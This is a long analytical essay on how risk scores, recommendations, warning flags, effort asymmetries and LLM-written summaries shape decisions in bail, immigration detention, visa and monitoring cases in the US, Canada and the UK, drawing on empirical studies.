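Kentucky scored defendants' risk before it added a recommendation on bail. A pretrial officer used a checklist, mostly about criminal history, to give each arrested person between 0 and 24 points, and phoned a judge within 24 hours. The officer could tell the judge whether the risk was low (0–5 points), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24), but did not give the number of points. The judge decided within minutes. From June 8, 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate. The scoring stayed the same, and high-risk defendants got no recommendation. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give the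 officer a short reason, such as "flight risk".

The legislature had chosen a generous cut-off of 14 points. About 90% of defendants fell below it, whereas judges had been releasing 32% without money bail. A cut-off of 4 points would have matched existing practice.

Albright analysed about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, excluding offences for which the same law required police to stop making arrests. After the change, the rate of release without money bail among low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points relative to the trend among high-risk defendants. This was an increase of about half from the initial rate of 31%.

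A sharper comparison uses only defendants near the cut-off. A defendant with 13 points differs little from one with 14, but after June 2011 there was a recommendation only for the one with 13.

| Gap in release without money bail | Before June 2011 | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between moderate and high risk (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Between low and moderate risk (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

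The recommendation accounts for 6.2 points of the 12.7-percentage-point gap in the top row. The judge also heard "moderate" instead of "high", and defendants just above the cut-off more often had an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when they produced a gap of 6.5 points, which is subtracted here.

The law also made judges consider the risk level, which until then had been optional, so some of the 6.2 points may come from judges who heard the level for the first time. The bottom row helps to estimate how many. Low- and moderate-risk defendants got the same recommendation, so any widening of the gap between them should reflect greater attention to the levels. The gap before the law was already 80% of the gap afterwards, which suggests that judges had been using the levels in about 80% of cases. On that basis, Albright calculates that new attention to the levels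 explains at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points, so the recommendation added between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Among defendants who scored 14 points, judges released only 16% without money bail, so the recommendation increased such releases by 30–40% in cases close to the cut-off.

The true uncertainty is wider than the "30–40%" range. That range allows for the unknown effect of the levels but treats the estimates in the table as exact, and the figures from before the law are based on less than three months of data. The increase is also only about five or six more people released in every hundred, which is a large percentage of a small number.

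The test assumes that judges who already knew the risk level learned nothing from the recommendation. This may not hold, because "moderate" gives no probability, and a judge might have concluded from the recommendation that moderate-risk defendants were less risky than the word had suggested. Albright also looked separately at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no points on the risk score. Judges could easily see without a tool that these defendants were low-risk, so new information is unlikely to explain why their rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

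Some judges, though, may have followed Kentucky's recommendation because it came from a statute and they thought the legislature was entitled to set the policy. A software vendor's recommendation would not have the same authority, so its effect could well be smaller.

### A recommendation to detain

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a tool that can also recommend the harsher outcome. Judges in a large mid-Atlantic city see two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for being arrested again. A 6 for rearrest always produces a recommendation to detain. Where the recommendation changes from release to detention, the release rate drops by nearly 14 percentage points. Part of this drop may come from the score itself, because the judge also sees a 6 instead of a 5. Albright could subtract the effect of a changed label using the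 months before recommendations existed, but this comparison has no such period.

The judges were far from obedient. In 37,855 cases, they overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

Most judges made less accurate decisions when they overrode the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look worse. They estimate that 90% of judges had more missed court dates and rearrests among the people they released than the algorithm would have had, while the other 10% had fewer. A recommendation that was harder to resist would therefore help most judges predict misconduct but make the best ones less accurate. The comparison suits this city because the law there requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. It could not show whether a visa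 officer or a caseworker who weighs several aims was right to override.

### Do officials follow the tool to avoid blame?

Nobody measured blame in Kentucky. Albright infers its role from the rise in lenient decisions and adds some anecdotes. For example, after a defendant released on low bail committed a lethal crime, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. In the abstract now on the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis website, Albright no longer mentions liability and says only that recommendations work by "changing the cost of certain decisions". That wording is equally consistent with recommendations acting as defaults and with recommendations protecting decision-makers from blame.

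The defendants with no points are a slight problem for the blame account. They seldom get into trouble after release, so a judge has little blame to escape, yet the effect on them was about as large in percentage points as the effect on others. One would expect this if some judges simply went along with the suggestion. It doesn't refute the blame account, however, because the size of the effect also depends on how many judges were close to changing their minds.

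Judges' own accounts are the most direct evidence of blame avoidance. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts. Judges in one county had a rule named after the local newspaper. One of them explained that it meant not wanting to appear in tomorrow's paper for today's decision. Another admitted using the risk score as a justification when a victim wanted someone locked up and the judge did not. In court, judges cited the score when it supported their decision, and otherwise said they were ruling "despite" the score and gave their own reason, often how serious they thought the charge was.

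This selective use confirms that officials value a score as cover, but a judge who cites the score after already deciding to release someone has not changed the decision because of it. Interviews can't show how often having that cover did change a decision. Esthappan also found that judges took a political risk when they released someone against the tool's advice, whereas nobody held them to account for detaining someone with a low score.

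For a recommendation to protect decision-makers from blame, someone must also back it. Esthappan cites an evaluation by Megan Stevenson in which Kentucky judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when the court administration's support for the tool waned.

### A detention tool that lost its options

The law requires US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to detain some people while the government tries to deport them. ICE can detain the others, release them on a bond of at least $1,500, or release them without bond, and its regulations require officers to decide case by case. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) describes the software that ICE launched nationally in January 2013 to help with these decisions. The software used database records and interview answers to rate each person's danger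 to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high. It then turned the two ratings into one of four recommendations: detain without bond, detain with the option of bond, release, or let a supervisor decide. An officer accepted the recommendation or gave reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor made the final decision.

Reformers had hoped the tool would reduce detention. But Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018) reports that the tool recommended release in only about 1,500 of more than 200,000 cases from July 2012, when ICE began a pilot, to December 2013, and that ICE officials frequently overrode even those recommendations. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2015), which audits ICE's parent department, found that the tool was time-consuming and not effective in determining whom to release.

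ICE judged the tool by how often staff overrode it. Koulish and Evans argue that this encouraged its designers to match the tool to staff decisions. Supervisors disagreed with low-risk recommendations more often than with high-risk ones, and later versions of the tool put people with the same histories into higher risk categories. A tool that exactly copied the habits of ICE's staff would never have been overridden, even if those habits were unsound. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) concludes that the software gave "a veneer of risk to a tool of punishment".

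In February 2015, under President Obama, ICE removed bond from the list of recommendations. The same update made a recent date of entry the main sign of flight risk and limited the release recommendation to people rated low on both scales. Koulish and Evans counted the final decisions in the New York City area for people whom the law did not require ICE to detain. Officials detained 60% of them without bond in 2014 and 92% in 2015. They offered bond to 559 people in 2014, 45 in 2015 and one in 2016.

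Stricter scoring alone probably doesn't explain why bond disappeared. In 2016 the New York office still released roughly one in twenty of these people outright, which is more lenient than bond, and the tool could still recommend release. It is hard to believe that only one person in about 1,500 was suited to bond, the middle option. Officials seem to have stopped granting bond once the tool stopped recommending it, although it was still lawful. But ICE may also have told them to stop, and the New York figures can't rule that out.

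Early in his presidency, Donald Trump signed an executive order calling for an end to "catch and release". On June 5, 2017, ICE also removed the release recommendation, so the software could recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor. The Department of Homeland Security said it made the change to bring ICE's processes into line with the order, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. Officers could still release people, as an ICE spokesman said in a news report that the plaintiffs quote in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*.

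### What the missing release recommendation can explain

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, estimated the effect of this sudden change using a regression discontinuity in time, which compares decisions shortly before a date with decisions shortly after it and looks for a jump. Releases, including those on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. After the change, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. Officers disagreed with that recommendation only slightly more often than before, and when they did order a release, supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

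Officers would have had good reason to override the tool more often. It now recommended detention for many people whom it would have released or referred to a supervisor a week earlier. A recommendation that appears in nearly every case also gives officers little information about the person. Yet they deferred to it almost as much as before.

One objection is that officers' decisions had changed before the software did. In February 2017 the Secretary of Homeland Security told staff to treat all immigration violations alike. Koulish and Evans found that overrides in the New York City area for people with a low public-safety rating then rose from about 15% in February to almost 40% in May. On their account, officers were already refusing to release low-risk people, and the June update made this practice official.

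Hausman's design deals with much of this objection. The 10% is the release rate just before the update, so it already includes whatever harshness had built up during the spring. A continuing decline would show up as a slope, whereas Hausman found a drop at the date of the change. But the design can't exclude a briefing or instruction that reached officers in the same week. It also says little about the long run, because releases might have fallen to 5% by the autumn anyway. (Overrides in New York fell quickly in June, but this does not mean that anyone had a change of heart. An officer who detained everybody was overriding the tool in May and agreeing with it in June.)

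The other objection, which is more damaging to any claim about the missing option alone, is that the update also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds and changed the flight-risk scores. Invented numbers, chosen to fit Hausman's findings, show why the referrals matter.

| Tool's output | Cases before | Released | Cases after | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Refer to supervisor | 27 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
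| Detain | 68 | 0 | 91 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 100 | 5 |

In this example, removing the release recommendation leads to only two fewer releases, because officers had already been overriding most of those recommendations. The cut in referrals leads to five fewer, and two extra overrides partly offset the loss. If supervisors had released only a tenth of the cases referred to them, and the tool had recommended release more often, the missing recommendation would account for most of the fall in releases. Hausman says the study cannot measure how much of the effect came from the new flight-risk scores and how much from the recommendations.

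The design therefore supports a claim about the whole software update, which roughly halved releases in the short run while the law and the officers' formal powers stayed the same. The missing release recommendation probably contributed, although no one can measure how much, since any officer who wanted to release someone without a referral now had to contradict the tool. The supervisors' behaviour supports this explanation, because they could no longer approve a release and say that the tool had recommended it. But they may also have been enforcing the new policy or looking at weaker cases.

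The result is also hard to generalize to judges. Before the update, ICE officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time and almost never overrode recommendations to detain. So most officers had not wanted the protection from blame that a release recommendation offered. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city showed nearly the reverse pattern of overrides. ICE officers also answer to supervisors, and may have read the new recommendation as an order from management. Hausman concludes that the agency changed its policy by changing its software, and that it should make such changes as openly as any other policy change.

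Later figures suggest that officers still rarely departed from the tool's recommendations. In the fiscal years 2022 and 2023, ICE released 3% of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended for detention, according to HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, a summary of a 2024 audit by the same inspector general. ICE also skipped the assessment for a third of the people it detained in 2023. The auditors examined 266 releases that went against a recommendation to detain and found insufficient reasons for 190 of them. That sample excluded cases in which an officer followed the tool and detained someone needlessly.

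## Warning flags, ready-made refusal text and one-click acceptance

ICE officers could accept the detention tool's recommendation without comment but had to give reasons for disagreeing. Requiring extra work for one choice can steer officials towards another, even when the screen offers every lawful option. A warning flag can also steer them, by drawing their attention to an adverse factor before they read the rest of the file.

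### How extra work changes a decision

Suppose a tool recommends enforcement action against someone, and an official has to accept or reject the recommendation. Let q be the official's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong. For simplicity, accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a right one are equally bad, with a cost of 1 each. Rejecting also takes extra work, which costs the official c. The expected cost of accepting is then q, and the expected cost of rejecting is (1 − q) + c, so the official rejects if

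q > (1 + c)/2.

If both buttons take the same work, c is 0, and the official rejects any recommendation that is more likely wrong than right. If c is 0.2, the official rejects only when q is above 60%, so the extra work changes the outcome only in files where q is between 50% and 60%. If 5 of every 100 files fall in that range, five more people face enforcement action for every 100 files, even though the official thought the tool was probably wrong about each of them.

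The extra work may also discourage the official from searching the file for grounds to reject. Someone who expects to accept in the end has little reason to look for them, so q may stay low because the official did not search.

Software that drafts refusal reasons makes it easier to refuse. Officials usually have to give written reasons for a refusal but not for a grant, so those who write everything by hand have a small incentive to grant. Writing reasons is also a check on the decision, because an official who struggles to explain a refusal may notice that the case for it is weak. An agency could fairly say that ready-made text only makes the two outcomes equally easy, but it may also weaken this check. In the research Druckman reviewed, framing effects tended to fade when people had to give a rationale, and it is doubtful that picking one from a menu has the same benefit.

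### Experiments on defaults and on giving reasons

In most experiments on defaults, the default is what happens if a person does nothing. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when there was no default. Changing the answer took one click, so effort can hardly explain the gap between opting in and opting out. People may have taken the default as advice, or as the normal state of affairs.

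Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, with a great deal of variation. For nudges in general, including defaults and reminders, Mertens, Herberg and colleagues (2022) put the average at 0.43 in *The Effectiveness of Nudging*. Such averages are too high if studies that find no effect tend to stay unpublished. When Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) adjusted the Mertens data for this in *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias*, the average fell to 0.04.

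By a standard conversion, if half of a group would choose an option anyway, an effect of 0.68 raises the share to about 77%, 0.43 to 69%, and 0.04 to 52%. The lowest figure averages over very different nudges, so it does not show that defaults are useless. Maier and colleagues considered the evidence inconclusive for changes to how options are arranged, a group that includes defaults. A designer can reasonably expect a default to have some effect, but cannot count on one as large as the organ-donation result.

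The review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) found that having to justify a decision makes people think more carefully only under certain conditions. They must learn that they will have to explain themselves before they form an opinion, and the audience must be well informed, have views they don't know, and care about how they reached the decision. People who have already decided tend to defend their decision instead. In the flight simulation reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors caused by trusting an automated aid too much.

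Those participants were accountable whether or not they agreed with the aid. By contrast, a tool that requires reasons only for disagreement may make people think harder before rejecting a recommendation, but it gives them no reason to do so before accepting one.

### Chinook, from spreadsheet to refusal notes

Two government systems, Canada's Chinook and the United Kingdom's IPIC, have features of this kind. The evidence on both shows what officials see and what they have to do, but does not measure how much the design changes their decisions.

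Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) built Chinook in Microsoft Excel to process applications from temporary residents, such as visitors and students. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, describes Chinook as a display tool with no artificial intelligence or built-in decision-making algorithm. Officers do not have to use it.

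For officers who use it, Chinook takes information from the department's main database and puts many applications in one spreadsheet, so they don't have to open several screens for each application. According to IRCC, the tool sorts applications by their status in the database, not by keyword.

The table can also show risk indicators and word flags, which officers themselves propose. A risk indicator alerts colleagues to a trend the department has detected or to "a particular factor of concern". If a file has no indicator or flag, the field reads "N/A". The department keeps the keywords secret because it believes publishing them could help people commit fraud.

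The officer then reviews the application and decides. IRCC says officers still read everything the applicant submitted, and that Chinook neither makes nor recommends decisions. To refuse, the officer selects the grounds, and Chinook fills in template text that the officer can edit. The officer records the decision in the main database, because Chinook stores nothing.

The refusal text is the part most likely to be one-sided. An officer who refuses the applicant in the invented visa file might select the earlier refusal and the small bank balance as grounds. Text built from those grounds will presumably leave out the permanent job, the family at home and the two earlier trips, unless the officer adds them. A reader of the notes then can't tell whether the officer found these facts insufficient or never considered them.

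IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), an updated version of the briefing, repeats that officers make the decisions. It leaves out the earlier statements about template refusal text and about not sorting by keyword, and doesn't explain why. The omissions may only be editing and are not evidence that either feature changed.

### What a flag is worth

A flag can be useful evidence. Suppose a risk indicator appears on the files of 30% of visitors who would overstay and 10% of those who would leave on time. In the invented population of 500 applicants, it would flag 30 of the 100 who would overstay and 40 of the 400 who would leave on time. Most flagged applicants (40 out of 70, or 57%) would still leave on time, compared with 84% of unflagged applicants (360 out of 430).

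An officer needs figures like these to give a flag the right weight, but IRCC would struggle to provide them because it does not track the use of indicators and keywords globally. Officers can't learn them from experience either, because refused applicants never get to show that they would have left Canada. A useless indicator can therefore stay in use for years.

The department says Chinook's keywords also identify "positive considerations", such as applications that may need faster processing, and gives weddings and conferences as examples. But urgency is not a reason to grant a visa. A wedding on 14 June is a reason to decide before that date, because a later approval would be useless to the applicant, though it is little evidence of whether the applicant will go home afterwards.

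The event may still be relevant to the decision in other ways. A cousin's wedding gives a visit a clear purpose and an end date, which may favour the applicant slightly. The applicant's own wedding to someone who lives in Canada could be a reason to stay. The word "wedding" can therefore be evidence for or against the applicant, and an officer has to read the file to find out which.

Such keywords therefore don't balance the risk indicators. A table that marks an applicant "brother overstayed" and "wedding" gives the officer an adverse factor and a deadline, though it may look two-sided. The favourable factors in the visa file, such as the permanent job, have no marker. IRCC's wording doesn't rule out other positive keywords that do bear on the decision. If they exist, the department could show this without publishing the risk indicators.

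### Faster review

In December 2020, IRCC measured Chinook's performance in a sample of overseas offices and found an efficiency gain of 18–30%. It attributes the gain to shorter delays from slow systems and internet connections, and says officers also needed less time to review each application. If "efficiency" means applications per hour, an officer who used to spend ten minutes on a file would now spend 7.7 to 8.5 minutes.

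IRCC also says that Chinook doesn't make reviews less thorough. That could be true if officers used to spend the saved time waiting for screens to load, but not if they now read fewer documents because the table seems to contain enough. The department's figure doesn't separate waiting from reading, and the briefing includes no measure of whether the faster decisions were as good as the slower ones.

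### What the Federal Court has held

Applicants can ask Canada's Federal Court to review a refusal. In *Ocran*, IRCC hoped the Court would settle whether the court record is complete when an officer has used Chinook. On 10 February 2022, the Court dismissed the application and found the officer's reasons reasonable, but it did not rule on the record because the parties were not directly disputing it. IRCC says this was the first ruling to mention Chinook by name. It sees the ruling as support for its view that decisions made with Chinook are as defensible as others, but concedes that the applicant had not challenged the tool.

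*Haghshenas* (2023) addressed Chinook more directly. As IRCC summarises the ruling, an officer's use of the tool is irrelevant, and the question is whether the decision is reasonable. To hold otherwise would "elevate process over substance". The department also notes, with some frustration, that several recent rulings linked Chinook to artificial intelligence, although it has said publicly that the tool uses none.

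The approach in *Haghshenas* makes sense as a rule for courts, but a court applying it could easily miss a framing effect. When a court reviews a decision for reasonableness, it asks whether the law and the facts can support the decision, and a discretionary decision may have more than one reasonable outcome. Suppose an officer would have granted a visa after reading the full file but refuses it after seeing a flag. If both outcomes are reasonable, the refusal stands, even though the flag changed the result.

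A court's ability to find bias depends partly on the record. In *Baker*, the Supreme Court could find an appearance of bias because it had Lorenz's notes, including their capital letters. IRCC says that any indicators or keywords on a file would appear in the notes in its main database. Those notes would not show where a flag appeared on the officer's screen or which other files were shown beside it. *Ocran* left open how much of this information a court should see.

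### Why a rising refusal rate proves little

If an office refuses more people after it starts using Chinook, the tool may not be the cause, because refusal rates also change when the applicants change. Suppose there are two groups of applicants, and officers refuse 20% of the first and 60% of the second. If the second group grows from a fifth of all applications to half, the overall refusal rate rises from 28% to 40%, although no officer has become stricter.

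Other software can have a similar effect, including the separate systems IRCC runs for analytics and automation. If such a system approves the easiest applications, officers are left with harder ones and will refuse a larger share of them. Faster processing can also raise the refusal rate for a while if an office uses the extra time to clear a backlog of weak applications. New instructions to officers could raise it too.

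Comparing officers who use Chinook with officers who don't would show the tool's effect only if the two groups handled similar files. Since the tool is optional, busy offices with many doubtful applications may be the most eager to use it. A better test would assign similar files at random to officers who can see the flags and officers who can't, and compare their decisions. A separate test could compare decisions made with and without the refusal text.

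The same caution applies to an unchanged refusal rate. If Chinook makes officers stricter with flagged applicants and more lenient towards those marked "N/A", the overall rate could stay the same even though the tool changes many individual outcomes.

### Accepting and rejecting in IPIC

The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) in immigration enforcement. It applies fixed rules to case records and recommends people for the next step, such as preparing a removal or tracing someone who has absconded. Much of what outsiders know about its screens comes from training manuals that the Home Office released with many passages redacted. Privacy International campaigns against surveillance and opposes the tool, but its *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) describes the screens in detail, and the Home Office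 has confirmed that staff accept or reject each recommendation.

A caseworker sees tabs with headings such as "barriers", "harm", "family status" and "vulnerability", and then accepts the recommendation, rejects it or puts it on hold. Accepting requires no explanation. To reject, the caseworker must choose a reason from a menu, which includes "reason not listed", and can usually add a written explanation. At least one manual also requires the caseworker to update other databases after a rejection, so that IPIC won't recommend the same person again.

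The manuals differ in what they ask caseworkers to check and in how long a decision stays open to change.

| Use of IPIC | Checks before the first decision | Time to change an acceptance | Time to change a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing removals | IPIC and the main case databases | 5 days | 20 days |
| Failed applications under the EU Settlement Scheme | None stated | Until the next weekly batch | Until the next weekly batch |
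| Reporting to the Home Office digitally | That the personal details are correct | 5 days | 20 days |
| Tracing absconders | IPIC and the main case databases | 5 days | 20 days |

In three of these versions, caseworkers have four times as long to change a rejection to an acceptance as to change an acceptance to a rejection. Privacy International lists this difference and the need to explain rejections among the tool's "design nudges". The manual on digital reporting says caseworkers should change an acceptance only if they made a mistake, but sets no such condition for changing a rejection.

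IPIC has no default in the strict sense, because a recommendation goes ahead only if someone accepts it, and a case on hold stays on hold until someone decides. The experiments in which doing nothing counted as agreement are therefore only a loose guide to IPIC. The calculation at the start of this section is a closer comparison, because there rejecting a recommendation just takes more work than accepting it.

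Even that comparison needs care, because the work doesn't always end when the caseworker clicks the button. A caseworker who accepts a recommendation for digital reporting still has to set the person up on the system. If that takes ten minutes and choosing a reason for rejection takes one, a caseworker in a hurry has an incentive to reject. Accepting is easier on the screen, but nobody has published timings for the whole task.

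There is also a good reason to ask caseworkers why they reject a recommendation. A rejection may mean the tool made a mistake, and according to the manual on removals, caseworkers' answers help to identify problems in the rules or the data. But the tool's designers also need to know about bad recommendations that caseworkers accept, and the screen collects no reasons for those.

A Home Office evaluation of an early trial reported an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier ways of working. Privacy International cites this as a sign that the Home Office recognised the risk of rubber-stamping. The rate could also have risen because the recommendations improved, since even a careful caseworker would then accept more of them. The evaluation also found that staff chose "reason not listed" disproportionately often, and recommended changing the menu. The menu may have lacked the right reasons,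 or staff may have picked the option that required the least thought.

### A monitoring review without an exit

Privacy International's complaint also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which the Home Office has used in its quarterly reviews of people who wear GPS ankle tags while on immigration bail. The tool can recommend keeping the tag or switching to a handheld tracker with a fingerprint scanner. It can't recommend ending the monitoring, so it leaves out a lawful option, as the US detention tool does after its updates.

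The review forms create the same difference in effort, because they come with standard text but Privacy International found none for removing the monitoring condition. The standard text also states that the tool has already considered proportionality, which discourages the caseworker from considering it again. Quality checks add to the difference, since the checker can send a case back for amendment if the caseworker approves a switch from an ankle tag to the handheld device, but sends feedback if the caseworker keeps the person on the tag.

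The Home Office carried out 1,768 quarterly reviews between 22 May and 14 August 2023, a period in which it says it used the tool in every case. It ended monitoring altogether in 0.9% of them, or about 16. Privacy International treats this as evidence of poor human review, but there is no comparable figure from before the tool. The Home Office also seems to consider ending monitoring mainly when the person or a lawyer asks for it, so quarterly reviews might rarely have ended it even without the tool.

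### The complaint and the Home Office's answer

Privacy International had already asked, in *Automating the hostile environment*, what would stop officials with heavy targets and backlogs from rubber-stamping recommendations when accepting them is so much less work. On 18 August 2025 it complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and asked it to investigate and to order the Home Office to stop the processing. Computer Weekly reported that the submission ran to 94 pages.

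Part of the complaint concerns Article 22 of the UK's data protection law, which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Human review exempts a decision from this restriction only if the review is meaningful. Privacy International cites an Amsterdam appeal court's finding that Uber's human checks on automated fraud findings were little more than a "symbolic act". It argues that the human reviews in IPIC have similar weaknesses, because caseworkers get little guidance on how to weigh the facts and the screen makes it easier to agree than to disagree.

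The Home Office had set out its position earlier, in a dispute over how much of the manuals it had to release, which is recorded in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024). The Home Office says that IPIC only suggests which case to work on next. It says it has no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations. It adds that accepting a recommendation does not trigger any action, because staff still have to enter the action in the main casework system. The manual on digital reporting supports this last point.

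The lack of a target for acceptances is only partly reassuring, because a target for the number of files handled per day would still favour whichever button is quicker. The Home Office also told the regulator that IPIC involves no profiling, but Privacy International says the department acknowledges in its own data protection assessment that it does.

The ICO accepted the Home Office's description of the tool in November 2024, but it was ruling on whether the department could withhold the blacked-out passages, not on whether the reviews are meaningful. The complaint came nine months later, and at the end of May 2026 Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* recorded no outcome. In October, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) still listed IPIC among the tools that the UK was trialling or using.

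## Case summaries written by language models

A case summary may shape how an official reads everything else, because it comes before the decision, whereas ready-made refusal text appears afterward. In *Baker*, the junior officer wrote the summary. Some agencies now produce summaries with a language model, which is software that learns to generate text from large amounts of existing text.

Any summary is an emphasis frame, since it selects and orders facts from a longer record. Johari (2026) adds, on the Refugee Law Initiative's blog, that a language model writes new text rather than retrieving passages from the record as a search tool does, and that it compresses complex testimony into "schematic prose". The official then reads facts that the model selected, partly in words the applicant never used.

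### How a summary changes an interview

Asylum interviews show the problem well, because the claimant's own account is often the main evidence and the official has to decide whether to believe it. The invented examples below show how a summary could change the impression made by a claimant's account of an arrest after a protest.

| What changes | In the interview | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The claimant names the police station, describes the cell and is unsure of the month | "Could not give the month of arrest" |
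| Order | The claimant describes the arrest at length, then mentions a cousin who lives safely in the capital | The cousin comes first |
| Tone | "They beat me" | "The claimant alleges mistreatment" |
| Certainty | "Maybe three days, I lost count" | "Detained for three days" |
| Headings | The claimant gives two different months and explains that people at home use another calendar | "Inconsistencies: date of arrest" |

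Some evidence suggests that models remove hesitation. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) counted hedges, words or phrases that make a statement less certain, in transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos before and after compression. Compression mainly removed conversational hedges. Formal hedges increased, but by a smaller amount, or showed no clear change, depending on how the model's input was set up. Claimants express most of their doubts in conversation, so they hesitate in the ways that compression tended to remove, although health videos are very different from asylum interviews.

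A summary that leaves out a claimant's hesitation can make a minor discrepancy look like stronger evidence against the claimant than it is. Suppose 10% of truthful claimants and 30% of untruthful ones confidently give two different dates for the same event. The likelihood ratio is 1/3, so an official who started at even odds should now think there is a 25% chance that the claimant is truthful. Suppose also that 30% of truthful claimants and 36% of untruthful ones give two dates but say they are unsure of one. The ratio is then 5/6, and the official should end up at 45%. If the summary leaves out the claimant's "maybe", the official will treat the uncertain answer as a confident one and end up at 25% instead.

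Omitting hedges can also help a claimant whose dates agree, because "detained for three days" sounds more confident than what the claimant said. The loss of hedges alone therefore doesn't show whether a set of summaries favors claimants or disadvantages them.

### Accurate but lopsided

A case summary can contain a factual error, such as giving the claimant's time in detention as three weeks instead of three days. It can also mislead when every word is true, for example by including only the month that the claimant couldn't remember and leaving out the rest of the account.

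The usual way to check a summary's accuracy is to look for support in the source for each statement. A summary of the invented visa file that gave only the three adverse factors would pass this check, but it would mislead an official as badly as an adverse-only list.

To find omissions, a checker has to start from the source and compare the summary against it. The checker also has to record whether each missing fact supports the claim or counts against it, because two summaries can omit the same number of facts but slant the case in opposite directions. For example, if a transcript contains ten supporting facts and ten adverse ones, a summary that keeps three supporting facts and six adverse ones omits eleven, and so does a summary that keeps six supporting facts and three adverse ones.

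The facts also differ in weight. A summary of the visa file might keep only the permanent job, the earlier refusal and the small bank balance. It would contain twice as many adverse factors as favourable ones, but the job has a ratio of 3 and the other two have ratios of 1/2. The odds of leaving on time would be 4 × 3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 3 to 1. That is 75%, close to the correct 80%. A better standard than equal numbers is whether a reader of the summary reaches about the same judgement as a careful reader of the whole record.

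### How often models change the framing

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured how often a summary differs in sentiment from its source. The models summarised interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN, and Amazon reviews of electronics. An earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), describes samples of 1,000 texts of each kind. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. On average across the summarising models, the summary's label differed from the source's in 26.42% of cases.

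| Model | Interviews with changed sentiment | Reviews with changed sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 24.8% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.9% | 14.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 26.2% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9% | 27.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41.9% | 26.5% |

The models are all small or old by the standards of late 2026. But the two newest, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, changed the sentiment of interviews most often, so a newer model does not necessarily solve the problem. In the earlier version, telling Llama-3-8B to be an unbiased summariser and not to alter the sentiment made little difference. Its rate of sentiment changes fell from 21.9% to 21.0% for interviews and rose from 14.5% to 15.2% for reviews.

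In 10.12% of cases, the summary was also clearly more similar to the first third of the source text than to the middle third. In an official interview, the interviewer largely decides what comes first, so the order of the questions could affect what a summary emphasises.

A change of sentiment is only a rough sign of a framing problem. In the peer reviews of the paper by Alessa and colleagues, one reviewer objected that many texts mix praise and criticism, while the method gives each text a single label. Labelling errors would also look like changes of framing. If GPT-4o-mini mislabelled one text in ten at random, about 18% of perfectly faithful summaries would appear to have changed. (The true figure would probably be lower, because a model that misreads a text is likely to misread its summary in the same way.)

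Some real changes are also defensible. One of the researchers' examples is a tablet review that praises the apps and appearance but ends with the customer returning the tablet. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and its summary negative. The summary drops some of the praise, but "negative" fairly describes a review by a customer who returned the product. The chair of the review process similarly said of the interviews that there would be no reason to summarise them if every part were equally relevant.

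The changes went in both directions. When GPT-3.5-turbo summarised interviews, 8.6% went from neutral to negative and 11.2% from negative to neutral. Only about 0.2% went from positive to negative or the reverse. An agency that looked only at the average sentiment of its summaries could therefore see almost no shift, even if the framing had changed in many individual cases.

### How far readers' choices move

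The same researchers tested whether these changes affect people. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or model-written summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, and those who read the originals said so in 52%.

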